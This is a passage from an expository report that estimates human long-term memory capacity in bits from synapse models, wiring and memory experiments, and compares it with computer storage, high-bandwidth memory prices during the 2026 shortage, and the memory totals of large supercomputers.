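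Slower learning makes memories last longer but start weaker. By the same formula, the value of q that maximizes lifetime lets a memory survive 3.7 million later ones, a number that grows in proportion to √N. But even when new, that memory is only 2.7 times as strong as the noise. A real brain reads its synapses less efficiently than an ideal observer, so it might never detect the memory.

Giving synapses more than two strengths helps to a limited extent. Fusi and Laurence Abbott showed in 2007 that having m strengths multiplies the number of memories by at most m², and the number still grows only with the logarithm of N. With 26 strengths, the 22 memories become at most about 15,000, or ten days' worth at one a minute. How a synapse approaches its limits matters much less. In *Soft-bound Synaptic Plasticity Increases Storage Capacity* (2012), van Rossum, Shippi and Barrett reported that performance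 improves by about 18% if strong synapses become harder to strengthen further, instead of stopping abruptly at a maximum.

Overwriting does have an advantage. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* compares networks with limited synaptic strengths to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped of old text to make room for new. These networks lose old memories but keep recent ones, while in a network with unlimited strengths, each additional memory lowers the quality of recall.

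A better solution is to let each synapse change at several speeds. In the cascade model that Fusi, Patrick Drew and Abbott published in 2005, repeated strengthening moves an already strong synapse into hidden states from which it is harder to weaken, without making it any stronger. New memories can then start out strong while older ones survive in the more resistant synapses. Both the initial strength of a memory and its lifetime grow as √N.

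Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this with a model they compare to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker represents the strength of the synapse, and learning adds liquid to that beaker or removes it. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each tube is narrower. A change therefore spreads quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and liquid flows back from the large beakers to the small ones. In a row of ten beakers, the slowest process takes about two million steps, or four years at one memory a minute. A memory's strength falls in proportion to 1/√t, compared with 1/t in the cascade model, and its lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses. For a brain with 10^14 synapses, Benna and Fusi estimate that this could extend capacity by a factor of almost 10^7.

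That factor assumes all 10^14 synapses contribute independently to the same memory. Fusi points out that in a Hopfield network, only the synapses on a single neuron count as independent, because all the neurons receive practically the same input. If a memory depends on 10,000 independent synapses, moving from √N to N gains a factor of about 100.

The model also requires complicated synapses. Benna and Fusi simulated synapses with ten variables of 40 levels each. Recording all ten would take 53 bits, of which the synapse's strength accounts for only 5.3. The other variables mostly protect memories from being overwritten. Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli showed in 2013 that some such complexity is unavoidable, because N synapses with two strengths and M internal states each cannot give a memory lifetime longer than about M√N. Measurements of spine size may therefore miss much of what determines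 how long a brain remembers.

Psychological experiments offer some support for these models, since human forgetting often follows a power law. But the exponent varies between experiments, partly because people rehearse their memories. Benna and Fusi proposed a more direct test, in which experimenters would strengthen and weaken a synapse at random at least 1,000 times and measure how long its strength stays correlated with earlier values. If their model is right, the correlation should fall in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time. Strengthening and weakening would have to balance closely, both in the experiment and in the brain, because the model's memory deteriorates badly otherwise.

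### Information in the wiring

The estimates so far assume that connections are fixed and only their strengths can change. The brain can also grow new synapses and remove old ones. If a new synapse can form with any of k neurons, the choice records log2(k) bits. Dix counted 34 bits per choice by treating every neuron in the brain as a possible partner, but a growing connection can reach only nearby branches. If eight neurons are within reach, the choice records 3 bits.

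Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda (2004), in *Cortical rewiring and information storage*, argued that rewiring could substantially increase the cortex's capacity, because most of its neurons are not connected to one another. They expected rewiring to require more elaborate biological machinery and to slow learning. Collins and Jin used their work and an earlier study by Stepanyants, Hof and Chklovskii to arrive at a raw capacity of 5 to 10 bits per synapse, including both wiring and strength. They divided this by ten to allow for redundancy, leaving about one bit per synapse, and multiplied by 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each to get 10^15 bits (125 terabytes), give or take a factor of ten.

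Collins and Jin call their division by ten a plausible allowance but do not derive it. The resulting one bit per synapse agrees with the network theories, which is some reason to trust it. Their total is at the high end mainly because they used the high synapse count. With the reference count, it would be a tenth as large.

Counting possible wirings also assumes that each one works differently. *The Formation of Multi-synaptic Connections* objects that behaviour depends on a network's activity, so two wirings should count as different states only if they produce different activity. An anatomist could distinguish many wirings that work in exactly the same way.

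### The claim of 10^8432 bits

The largest published estimate of brain capacity, about 10^8432 bits, comes from confusing the number of possible states with the number of bits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2003) made the estimate in *Discovering the Capacity of Human Memory*, reasoning that the brain represents knowledge in the connections between neurons. Techdirt's *Brain Still Has A Bit More Memory Than Computers* (2003) repeated the number as bytes and compared it with 10^12 bytes for the largest computer memories. A reader objected that physicists put the capacity of the observable universe at about 10^120 bits.

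The number 10^8432 matches the number of ways to choose 1,000 neurons out of 10^11. It counts possible configurations, and the number of bits needed to specify one of them is the base-2 logarithm of that count. The correct figure is therefore about 28,000 bits (3.5 kilobytes), enough to record which 1,000 neurons a single neuron connects to. Doing this for all 10^11 neurons would take 2.8 × 10^15 bits (350 terabytes), which is close to Dix's estimate of the wiring.

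### Recent theories with higher limits

A Hopfield network fails when many wrong memories together outweigh the right one. Krotov and Hopfield reduce the wrong memories' influence by raising the similarity between the network's current state and each stored memory to a higher power. In a network of 1,000 neurons, the right memory has a similarity of 1,000, and an unrelated one typically has a similarity of about 32, positive or negative. In an ordinary network, the unrelated memory therefore has about a thirtieth of the right one's influence. If influence grows with the cube of similarity, that share falls to about a thirty-thousandth, and the number of memories the network can recall without error rises from 72 to about 4.8 million.

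This doesn't give more memory per adjustable setting. The larger network needs connections that each join four neurons, and 1,000 neurons can form about 4 × 10^10 groups of four. Dividing the stored bits by that number gives 0.12 bits per setting, compared with 0.14 in the ordinary network when each pair of neurons counts once. The larger network stores more memories per neuron, but a brain could benefit only if it had something that acted as a four-neuron connection.

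Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, propose that astrocytes help store memories. One astrocyte can have branches around more than a million synapses. These branches respond to activity at the synapses, influence them in return, and may pass calcium to one another inside the cell. Activity at one synapse could therefore affect a distant synapse through the astrocyte, linking the pairs of neurons that the two synapses connect. The model stores memories in how readily calcium moves between each pair of branches. The number of memories it can store grows as N³ for N neurons, while the total number of neurons, synapses and branches grows only as N².

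Kozachkov and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs about one parameter for every bit it stores. In its full form, every branch must have its own adjustable link to every other branch. For 1,000 fully connected neurons with a million synapses, that means roughly 10^12 links inside one cell, which seems biologically implausible. Fewer links would still help, but not as much. If each branch exchanged calcium with only ten others, the same rule would allow about ten memories per neuron. The researchers showed in simulations that the network can recall stored images, and a version they trained with a standard AI method could fill in pictures missing about 40% of their pixels.

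Animal and cell experiments increasingly suggest that astrocytes play a role in memory. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*, a 2025 review, describes work by Williamson and colleagues in which astrocytes that were active during learning became active again during recall. *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory* (Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of astrocytes help to stabilise memories over several days. Astrocytes could do both even if synapses held all the content. To test whether the links inside an astrocyte store memories, Kozachkov and colleagues suggest blocking the movement of calcium within the cells. Their model predicts that this would severely impair recall, but they did not run the experiment themselves.

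## Memory experiments: measuring what people learn and keep

Memory experiments measure what people have actually learned, while anatomy and network theory are used to estimate the most a brain could hold. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) reached his figure of about 10^9 bits by several methods, which gave roughly the same result.

### Memory as a channel

Landauer worked at Bell Communications Research and borrowed his approach from the study of telephone lines. An engineer can measure what a line carries by comparing what goes in with what comes out, without opening the cable. Landauer treated memory as a line from the past to the future. The input is whatever a person reads, sees or hears, and the output is what the person can show they remember in a later test.

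Merkle describes how he analysed experiments of this kind, some his own and some by other researchers. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music, then took a test minutes to days later. The questions were often true-or-false or multiple-choice, because even a faint memory can help someone pick the right answer. A second group often took the same test without having seen the material. Their scores measured how much an intelligent person could guess, and only the difference between the two groups' scores counted as memory.

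Suppose that people who have read a passage answer 80% of true-or-false questions about it correctly, and people who haven't read it answer 60% correctly. By Shannon's formula, an answer that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time provides 0.03. Reading the passage adds about a quarter of a bit per question. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying and got close to two bits a second for every kind of material.

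Pictures needed a different calculation, which Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, set out in full. The subject sees a series of pictures, then a pair made up of one old picture and one new one, and has to choose the old one. Landauer's model gives every picture a random code of b bits. If the new picture happens to have the same code as any of the n pictures in memory, the subject cannot tell the two apart and guesses, with half the guesses correct. The code length that produces a proportion p of correct answers is

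b = −log2[1 − (2p − 1)^(1/n)]

The model gives 10.0 bits a picture when people see 20 pictures and get 99% correct, and 10.2 bits when they see 400 and get 86% correct. Brady and colleagues treat this agreement as support for the model, since a real property of memory should not depend on how many pictures the experimenter used. Larger experiments gave up to 14 bits a picture.

Landauer also measured knowledge that people already had. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that he used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and found that encoding the sounds of a word took about 30 to 50 bits. At that rate, a vocabulary of 40,000 words would need 1.2 to 2 million bits. The total of 10^9 bits works out to 25,000 bits per word, so nearly all of it has to be knowledge other than how words sound.

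### The lifetime sum

Learning two bits a second for 16 hours a day adds up to 115,200 bits a day, or 42 million a year. Over 70 years this comes to 2.9 × 10^9 bits (370 megabytes) before any forgetting. Landauer also allowed for loss. Someone learning at this rate would hold 10^9 bits at the age of 70 if they lost a steady 4% or so of the stored total each year.

However, people lose most of what they forget soon after learning it, so a test given after an hour or a day counts much that they will have forgotten within a month. Other memories last for decades. In 1975, Harry Bahrick and colleagues tested people on the names and faces in their school yearbooks. Scores stayed around 90% for 15 years before declining markedly, though for faces the decline began only after about 35 years. But pupils see their classmates almost every day for years, while a laboratory subject sees each picture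 once. Neither kind of experiment measures the rate at which people lose ordinary experience, so the allowance for forgetting is one of the weaker parts of the calculation.

The input rate is also uncertain, because it comes from people who were trying to remember. Standing tried looking at slides for five days himself and found it "extremely gruelling and unpleasant" (*Learning 10,000 Pictures*, 1973). Someone who spends the day driving a familiar route may learn much less per second than someone studying for a test. Merkle acknowledges that Landauer's figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

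### The exchange of 1988

*Cognitive Science* had published the estimate and, in 1988, carried a detailed critique of it. Landauer replied in the same volume with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (Landauer, 1988). His main point, as the title indicates, was that the 10^9 bits measure stored content rather than capacity.

Tests can also miss much of what a memory contains. A security camera may hold a week of film, but if someone asks only whether a red car went past, the answer reveals one bit. People's answers on a test therefore establish only the minimum amount of information in their memory.

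### How many pictures can people remember?

Picture experiments come closest to testing whether memory fills up. Standing showed groups of five students between 20 and 10,000 ordinary photographs, for five seconds each, and tested them about two days later on pairs of one old and one new photograph. The group that saw 10,000 viewed 2,000 a day for five days and made an average of 27.2 errors in 160 pairs. Since half of all guesses are right, the students must have guessed on about 54 pairs, which means they recognised about two-thirds of the pictures, or 6,600.

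Standing found that when the number of pictures shown doubled, the number people remembered rose by a factor of about 1.9, with no sign of an upper limit. He calculated that people shown a million especially striking pictures, such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth, would remember 731,400 of them, but nobody has checked this. No group had seen more than 1,000 of the striking pictures, and showing a million at 2,000 a day would take 500 days.

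People could succeed on his test with only a vague memory, because the two photographs in a pair were usually very different. Someone who remembers seeing a wedding can pick it over a beach without remembering anything else about the picture. Brady and colleagues therefore tested memory for details. Fourteen adults looked at pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours, then saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they had seen before. They were right 92.5% of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. They didn't know beforehand which pictures would be tested or what the alternatives would be, so they couldn't have known which details would be useful.

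During the viewing, they also had to press a key whenever a picture appeared a second time. They caught about 80% of the repeats even when 1,023 other pictures and about two hours separated the two showings, and they pressed the key wrongly only 1.3% of the time.

The table applies Landauer's formula to these and earlier experiments. Standing cites Roger Shepard's experiment, and the fourth row comes from *Perception and memory for pictures* (Standing, Conezio and Haber, 1970).

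| Experiment | Items | Time per item | Delay before test | Correct | Bits per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepard, pictures | 612 | 6 seconds | none | 98% | 13.9 |
| Standing, words | 1,000 | 5 seconds | 2 days | 81% | 11.0 |
| Standing, pictures | 1,000 | 5 seconds | 2 days | 88% | 11.9 |
| Standing and colleagues, pictures | 2,560 | 10 seconds | up to 3 days | 90% | 13.5 |
| Brady and colleagues, different kinds of object | 2,500 | 3 seconds | same day | 92% | 13.8 |
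| Standing, pictures | 10,000 | 5 seconds | 2 days on average | 83% | 14.6 |

Shepard's result works out to 2.3 bits a second, and Standing's thousand words to about 2.0, including the short gaps between slides. Both are very close to Landauer's rate, but part of that agreement comes from the pace the experimenters chose. Standing and colleagues report that cutting the viewing time to one second a picture did not seriously harm performance. If people remembered nearly as much in a tenth of the time, they took in nearly ten times as many bits a second.

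The formula's result also depends only weakly on how much people remember. Standing tested one man, R, a gifted mathematician with an unusually poor memory, who retained about 250 of 1,000 photographs, while ordinary students retained 770. The formula gives 9.5 bits a picture for R and 11.9 for the students. Most of those bits come from the size of the set, because each code has to differ from a thousand others, and R saw as many pictures as the students did.

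The codes in the experiment by Brady and colleagues can be stored in fewer bits. With 13.8 bits per code, there are about 14,000 possible codes. A checklist with one box for each possible code, ticked if that code has come up, is enough to pass the test. It takes about 14,000 bits, or 5.7 bits for each of the 2,500 pictures. Writing out every code in full takes more because it also records the order of the pictures, which isn't needed for the test. By the same method, R needed at most 0.7 bits a picture, compared with 3.8 for the students. Landauer's picture estimate may therefore be too high by a factor of two or more, though this is still within the error he allowed.

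To account for memory of detail, Brady and colleagues added two bits for telling apart objects of the same kind and two more for state or pose, which raised the total from 13.8 to 17.8 bits per picture. They describe this as an order-of-magnitude increase, from about 14,000 unique codes to 228,000, but the number of bits rose only 29%. At 17.8 bits each, all 2,500 pictures come to 44,500 bits (5.6 kilobytes), less than a small digital photograph normally occupies.

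More questions about each picture would add more bits, but Brady and colleagues warn against extending the count far in this way, because the answers overlap. Someone who remembers that a door was open probably also knows something about the angle from which the picture showed it. They regard their figure as a lower bound and say it does not measure the information in the visual memory itself.

These scores also don't apply to everything people see. Nearly all of the 2,500 objects were of different kinds, which made them harder to confuse. Standing mentions a 1970 experiment by Goldstein and Chance in which people did badly with pictures chosen to be easily confused. People see many similar kitchens, corridors and parked cars in everyday life, so multiplying the laboratory result by the number of things a person sees in a lifetime would give far too high a total.

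### The information in a language

Knowledge of a language builds up over years and lasts, so measuring it avoids some of the problems with testing memory for pictures seen once. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much an adult English speaker must have learned about the language itself. At each level, from sounds to grammar, they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning and counted the difference in bits. Their best guess for the whole language was about 12.5 million bits (1.6 megabytes).

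| What the speaker has learned | Low estimate, bits | Best guess, bits | High estimate, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sounds of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Frequency of words | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

For speech sounds, they assumed that a child starts out not knowing where the boundaries between them lie. One cue that separates "b" from "p" is the time between the release of the lips and the start of the voice. An adult knows the typical values closely, which reduces the uncertainty by a few bits for each cue. With 50 sounds at 15 bits each, the total is 750 bits.

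They measured how unpredictable the sounds of each word are to someone who knows the usual sound patterns of English. A word takes 43 bits on average if each sound is guessed without context, but 16 if the three sounds before it are known. The average was still falling quickly as more context was added, so they chose 10 bits as their best guess and multiplied it by a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms.

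Meanings make up 96% of the total and are the hardest part to estimate. Mollica and Piantadosi pictured meanings as regions in a many-dimensional space, so that learning the word "accordion" narrows the possibilities from the whole space to one small region. They estimated the region's size by comparing the distance between neighbouring words with the distance between remote ones in WordNet, a database of English words linked by meaning. This gave 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension. At 1 bit for each of 300 dimensions, a word's meaning takes 300 bits, and 40,000 words take 12 million bits.

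The number of dimensions comes from earlier research, which put it between 100 and 500. With 100 dimensions and half a bit for each, the estimate falls from 12 million bits to 2 million. The low estimate in the table doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, because it assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match each one to the right word. Choosing among all possible pairings takes 553,809 bits, or about 14 per word. The true number could also be higher than the best guess, because a word's meaning may be more precise than the distance to its nearest neighbour suggests.

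At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, someone could learn 12.5 million bits in 108 days of waking hours. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that people learn that much about English over 18 years, or about 1,900 bits a day, which would take 16 minutes at Landauer's rate. The two findings are compatible because Mollica and Piantadosi counted knowledge of English but not what people learn through it. Their total includes the meaning of "accordion" but not the memory of who played one at a wedding.

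### Ten bits a second

Learning at a faster rate than Landauer's would allow a larger lifetime total, so it matters how quickly people can handle information. An expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, with five characters a word, makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Measurements of other tasks over most of a century have given similar results, both for taking in information and for acting on it.

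The sense organs collect about 100 million times as much, on the order of gigabits (billions of bits) a second. Why so little of it reaches behaviour remains largely unexplained.

If 10 bits a second were also the most that could enter memory, a person could take in at most 1.5 × 10^10 bits (1.8 gigabytes) in 70 years of waking hours. This is only five times the total at Landauer's rate and less than a thousandth of what 10^14 synapses would hold at one bit each.

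However, the measurement includes only choices that matter to the task. For a typist, it leaves out the exact paths her fingers follow and the muscle control that keeps her upright, because neither affects which letters appear on the page. Including them would raise the rate, perhaps by a great deal. The brain could also learn from sights and sounds that never lead to a choice. Ten bits a second is therefore a reasonable limit for deliberate study, but it is doubtful as a limit on all learning.

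### Exceptional memorisers

The best-documented feats of memory are less remarkable when measured in bits, and they are weak evidence that ordinary people use only a small part of their capacity. Andrea Muzii, a competitive memoriser, learned a 630-digit number in five minutes. A random digit carries 3.3 bits, so he took in about 2,100 bits, or 7 a second. That is three or four times Landauer's rate, but still below 10 bits a second. Such competitors practise for years, and a test straight afterwards doesn't measure how much they keep.

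The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew Rome from memory after a 45-minute helicopter flight. If he remembered 1,000 buildings, each with one of 1,000 possible combinations of position and style, he stored about 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits in total. That is about 4 bits per second of flight. Both figures of 1,000 are guesses, and he made some mistakes, but the rate would stay below 10 bits per second even if he had remembered twice as much.

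Older cases rest on weaker evidence. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man known as S for many years and thought his memory had no limits. S had extremely vivid mental imagery and remembered things by picturing them along an imagined route. But how much someone remembers is evidently a poor guide to how well they think. Standing contrasts S with R, who reported almost no mental imagery and had a poorer memory than several hundred other people Standing had tested. Standing nevertheless considered R far more intelligent than S.

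The most frequently cited case is Kim Peek, an American who partly inspired the film *Rain Man*. Popular accounts credit him with knowing about 12,000 books by heart. If each book has 500,000 characters at one bit per character, 12,000 books hold 6 × 10^9 bits (750 megabytes). Taking in that much at 10 bits a second would fill every waking hour for 28 years. So either Peek learned much faster than other people or he did not know every book word for word. Finding out which would require scoring his recitation of random pages from a random sample of the books. Even if the claim were entirely true, it would raise Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits by less than a factor of ten, leaving it far below the estimates from anatomy.

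### What the tests leave out

How much people seem to know depends on how they are tested. Standing gave students 200 photographs to learn and had them describe as many as they could. They recalled about 52, but when they had to pick the old picture from each pair, their scores implied that they had kept 175. For nonsense syllables, the numbers were 11 and 49. A recall test alone would have missed more than two-thirds of what the students remembered, and people may have other knowledge that even a recognition test doesn't detect.

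Skill is a large omission from Landauer's measurements. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure how many bits a person acquires in learning to ride a bicycle. A rider has to know how far to turn the handlebars at each speed and angle of lean, yet most riders could not answer questions about it. To measure this knowledge, researchers would have to work out how many ways of riding are possible and how precisely practice picks out the good ones, and they have no agreed way to do this.

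Perceptual learning, which makes people better at seeing or hearing differences, is just as hard to count. Denis Cousineau practised searching displays of unfamiliar objects for a target, and over about 70 sessions he became much faster. When he trained again 22 years later, he had kept much of the improvement and was still much faster with the old objects than with new ones of the same design. His brain had held that information for two decades, but a test of which objects he remembered would not have measured it.

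Controlling for guessing can also hide knowledge. People who have read a text and a control group who haven't both use their knowledge of English to guess the answers to questions about it, so subtracting one group's score from the other's removes that knowledge from the result. This is the right way to measure what one passage adds, but it can entirely miss knowledge that everybody acquires in early childhood, such as how objects look from different angles or how speech sounds, because no adult control group lacks it. A child's eyes and ears supply a huge amount of raw material for such learning, and the rate at which adults memorise text is a poor guide to how much of that material the child's brain keeps.

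### How 10^9 bits and 10^14 synapses can both be right

If people hold 10^9 bits in 10^14 synapses, the brain uses 100,000 synapses for each bit. Luke (2009), in *The Jaguar Supercomputer*, a mailing list post, quotes Matt Mahoney on a similar gap. Mahoney suggested that the brain stores things redundantly to survive damage, and that Landauer's tests leave out the low-level learning that goes into vision. He gave no numbers for either explanation, though both are plausible.

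Interference between memories explains only a small part of the gap. At the Hopfield network's 0.14 bits per synapse, 10^14 synapses would still hold 14,000 times as much as Landauer's estimate. Overwriting can explain far more. In the theory of simple two-state synapses, a brain of this size that never stops learning could keep a memory through at most about 3.7 million later ones. If each memory held 14 bits, like one of the pictures, the total would be about 5 × 10^7 bits (6.5 megabytes), a twentieth of Landauer's figure, though synapses that change at several speeds could hold much more. So a brain with a vast number of synapses could still store little if it has to learn quickly and go on learning for life.

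Landauer speculated instead that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more hardware than its stored content strictly needs. *Memory Without Organization* (Landauer, 1975) had earlier described a model that suggests how spare room might help. In this model, memory is a space full of storage sites. New information goes to a site near whatever arrived just before it, regardless of subject, and a search spreads outwards until it finds what it needs. Because the information isn't organized by subject, the search could take a long time. Keeping several copies of a fact in different places would shorten it, but the extra copies would take up space without increasing the number of facts stored.

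These explanations can all be true at once, and the experiments cannot show how much each contributes. Some of the 100,000 synapses per bit may hold spare copies or protect against forgetting, while others may hold skills and perceptual knowledge that nobody has measured. The second possibility matters more for a comparison with computers, because a machine would need that unmeasured knowledge to do everything a person does, whereas an engineer might find a more efficient way to protect memories or search through them.

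## Computer hardware: capacity, bandwidth and price

The storage needed to match a brain depends on whether one counts remembered bits or synapses. Landauer's estimate of 10^9 remembered bits, or one for every 100,000 synapses, would take up a small part of any phone's storage. The popular assumption of one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, which fits on a few disks. But running a network requires reading its parameters as well as storing them, and the memory that AI chips read from costs roughly a thousand times as much per terabyte as disk did in 2015.

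### Four kinds of memory

A hard disk records data as magnetic marks on spinning platters, so it has to wait for the right mark to pass under the reading head. Flash memory traps electric charge in cells and has no moving parts. Both keep their contents when the power goes off. A computer's working memory, DRAM, holds each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. However, a processor can read DRAM much faster than flash.

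High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips placed beside the processor and connected to it by a very large number of short wires. Fetching a single item takes about as long as it does from ordinary DRAM, but many more items arrive together. AI systems run on processors called accelerators, which have their own HBM and do many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a design first used for computer games, and Google makes its own kind, the TPU.

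The table gives round figures for one large device of each kind. The accelerator is Google's TPU v7.

| Memory | Capacity of one device | Read speed | Time to read all of it | Price per terabyte, or latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | 25 terabytes | 0.25 gigabytes a second | 28 hours | $30 in 2015 |
| Flash drive | 120 terabytes | 7 gigabytes a second | 4.8 hours | up 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026 |
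| DRAM module | 128 gigabytes | 51 gigabytes a second | 2.5 seconds | roughly tripled during 2026 |
| HBM on one accelerator | 192 gigabytes | 7.4 terabytes a second | 26 milliseconds | $24,000–$44,000 (forecast for 2027) |

AI Impacts used the same disk price to estimate that a brain's worth of storage would cost $300 to $3,000. The HBM price comes from the market research firm TrendForce, which expects HBM4, the newest generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At eight gigabits per gigabyte, that is $24 to $44 per gigabyte. The TPU v7 uses an older generation, which may cost somewhat less.

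### The memory shortage

Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, so a projection that they would keep falling after 2015 would have been badly wrong for that year. Contract prices for DRAM rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and were forecast to rise by about another 20% in the fourth, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), a Chinese news report on TrendForce's estimates. Together, these increases would roughly triple the price. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a lower TrendForce forecast of 10–15% for conventional DRAM in the fourth quarter, which would bring the price to 2.8 to 2.9 times its starting level. It also gives the flash forecast in the table.

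The main cause is demand from AI services. Larger models need more memory to hold their parameters, and longer conversations need more working memory for each user. Manufacturers have also shifted production towards HBM, which leaves less capacity for ordinary DRAM. The industry is concentrated too: Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market shares in a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026).

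Figures in the same report suggest that many buyers' prices rose by less than the headline increases. Total DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in the third quarter, to $192.6 billion. If every buyer had paid 40% more, revenue would have risen by at least 40% unless manufacturers had shipped less memory. Long-term contracts with price ceilings now cover nearly half of all purchases, which probably explains part of the difference. A small laboratory without such a contract would have paid the full increase.

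Forecasts of DRAM supply conflict. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce, according to 聯合新聞網, expects shipments to keep growing as manufacturers add capacity. Both could be right if the sources mean the supply left over for ordinary customers, but a fall of that size in total output would be hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast. TrendForce still expects prices to keep rising, and its quarterly forecasts for 2027 add up to a further increase of 8% to 31% by the end of the year.

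TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and that the companies' total capital spending will grow by half between those years. If so, their spending on memory will more than double in 2027, and their spending on everything else, including buildings and processors, will fall by about 9%.

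The shortage may also reduce the memory on each accelerator. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, is reportedly considering stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12 for its planned Rubin Ultra. IT之家 reports that this would cut each accelerator's HBM by a third and let the same supply of memory chips equip 50% more accelerators. A buyer who needed a fixed amount of HBM would have to buy 50% more accelerators. Each gigabit would also cost 10% to 20% more, because every stack needs a base chip regardless of how many layers it has.

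Storage remains feasible despite this. Even if disks cost ten times what they did in 2015, 100 terabytes would cost only $30,000. The shortage affects the faster kinds of memory, which matter for speed.

### Reading 100 terabytes

Four disks of 25 terabytes hold 100 terabytes and cost $3,000 at the 2015 price. Reading all four at once, at 0.25 gigabytes a second each, takes about 28 hours. A network whose parameters filled these disks, and that used every parameter once per word, would need 23 days to produce a 20-word sentence.

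Holding the same 100 terabytes in HBM takes 521 accelerators with 192 gigabytes each. The accelerators read their shares in parallel at 7.37 terabytes a second each, so a complete read takes 26 milliseconds and can be repeated 38 times a second. At TrendForce's price range for HBM4, the memory costs between $2.4 million and $4.4 million.

That price excludes processors, which everyone who buys HBM for this purpose also buys. Each $10,000 in the price of a complete accelerator adds $5.2 million to the total. A system of this kind, including networking, power and cooling, therefore probably costs tens of millions of dollars.

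Per terabyte, the HBM costs 800 to 1,500 times as much as the disks, but the system reads 3.8 million times as fast. Per unit of read speed, the disks therefore cost several thousand times as much as the HBM, although the comparison uses a 2015 disk price and a 2027 memory price. Matching the accelerators' read speed would take about 15 million disks.

### Machines with a petabyte of fast memory

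Several existing machines have far more than 100 terabytes of HBM. Google connects its TPUs into groups called pods. A v3 pod had 1,024 chips with 32 gigabytes each, or 33 terabytes, enough for 10^14 synapses at two bits each. The v7 pod has 9,216 chips with 192 gigabytes each, or 1.77 petabytes. That exceeds the petabyte in the Salk Institute's press release, which is the high end of the popular estimates based on spine sizes.

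The largest of these totals belongs to Fugaku, a general-purpose supercomputer installed in Japan in 2020, before the present AI boom. Graph500, which ranks computers by how fast they search large networks, lists it with 152,064 processing units and about 4.87 million gigabytes of memory, or nearly five petabytes. Each unit has 32 gigabytes, all of it HBM.

LineShine, in Shenzhen, is first in the general supercomputer ranking and also has more than a petabyte of memory. It has 13,789,440 processor cores (TOP500, 2026). Each processor has 304 cores and 32 gigabytes of HBM, according to Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*. That works out to 45,360 processors with a total of 1.45 petabytes of HBM. At 690 watts each, the processors would draw 31 megawatts, as much as about 1.6 million human brains at 20 watts each.

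| Machine | Chips | HBM per chip | Total HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 rack | 72 | 288 gigabytes | 21 terabytes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 128 gigabytes | 49 terabytes |
| Google TPU v4 pod | 4,096 | 32 gigabytes | 131 terabytes |
| Nvidia H100 cluster in Dallas | 8,192 | 80 gigabytes | 655 terabytes |
| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 96 gigabytes | 860 terabytes |
| LineShine | 45,360 | 32 gigabytes | 1.45 petabytes |
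| Google TPU v7 pod | 9,216 | 192 gigabytes | 1.77 petabytes |
| Fugaku | 152,064 | 32 gigabytes | 4.87 petabytes |

These totals combine the memory of many chips, and a chip reads its own HBM much faster than it can fetch data from another chip. Connections between racks are also slower than those within one. Nvidia and Huawei have concentrated on building fast connections within groups of up to a few hundred chips, and customers then connect many such groups over a slower network. To benefit from the combined memory, a program must have each chip work mainly on its own share of the parameters and send only results to the others.

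Machines of this kind have become harder to build outside the AI companies. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 Top500 list were new, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of getting memory and other parts while the largest cloud companies dominate the market.

### Traversed edges per second

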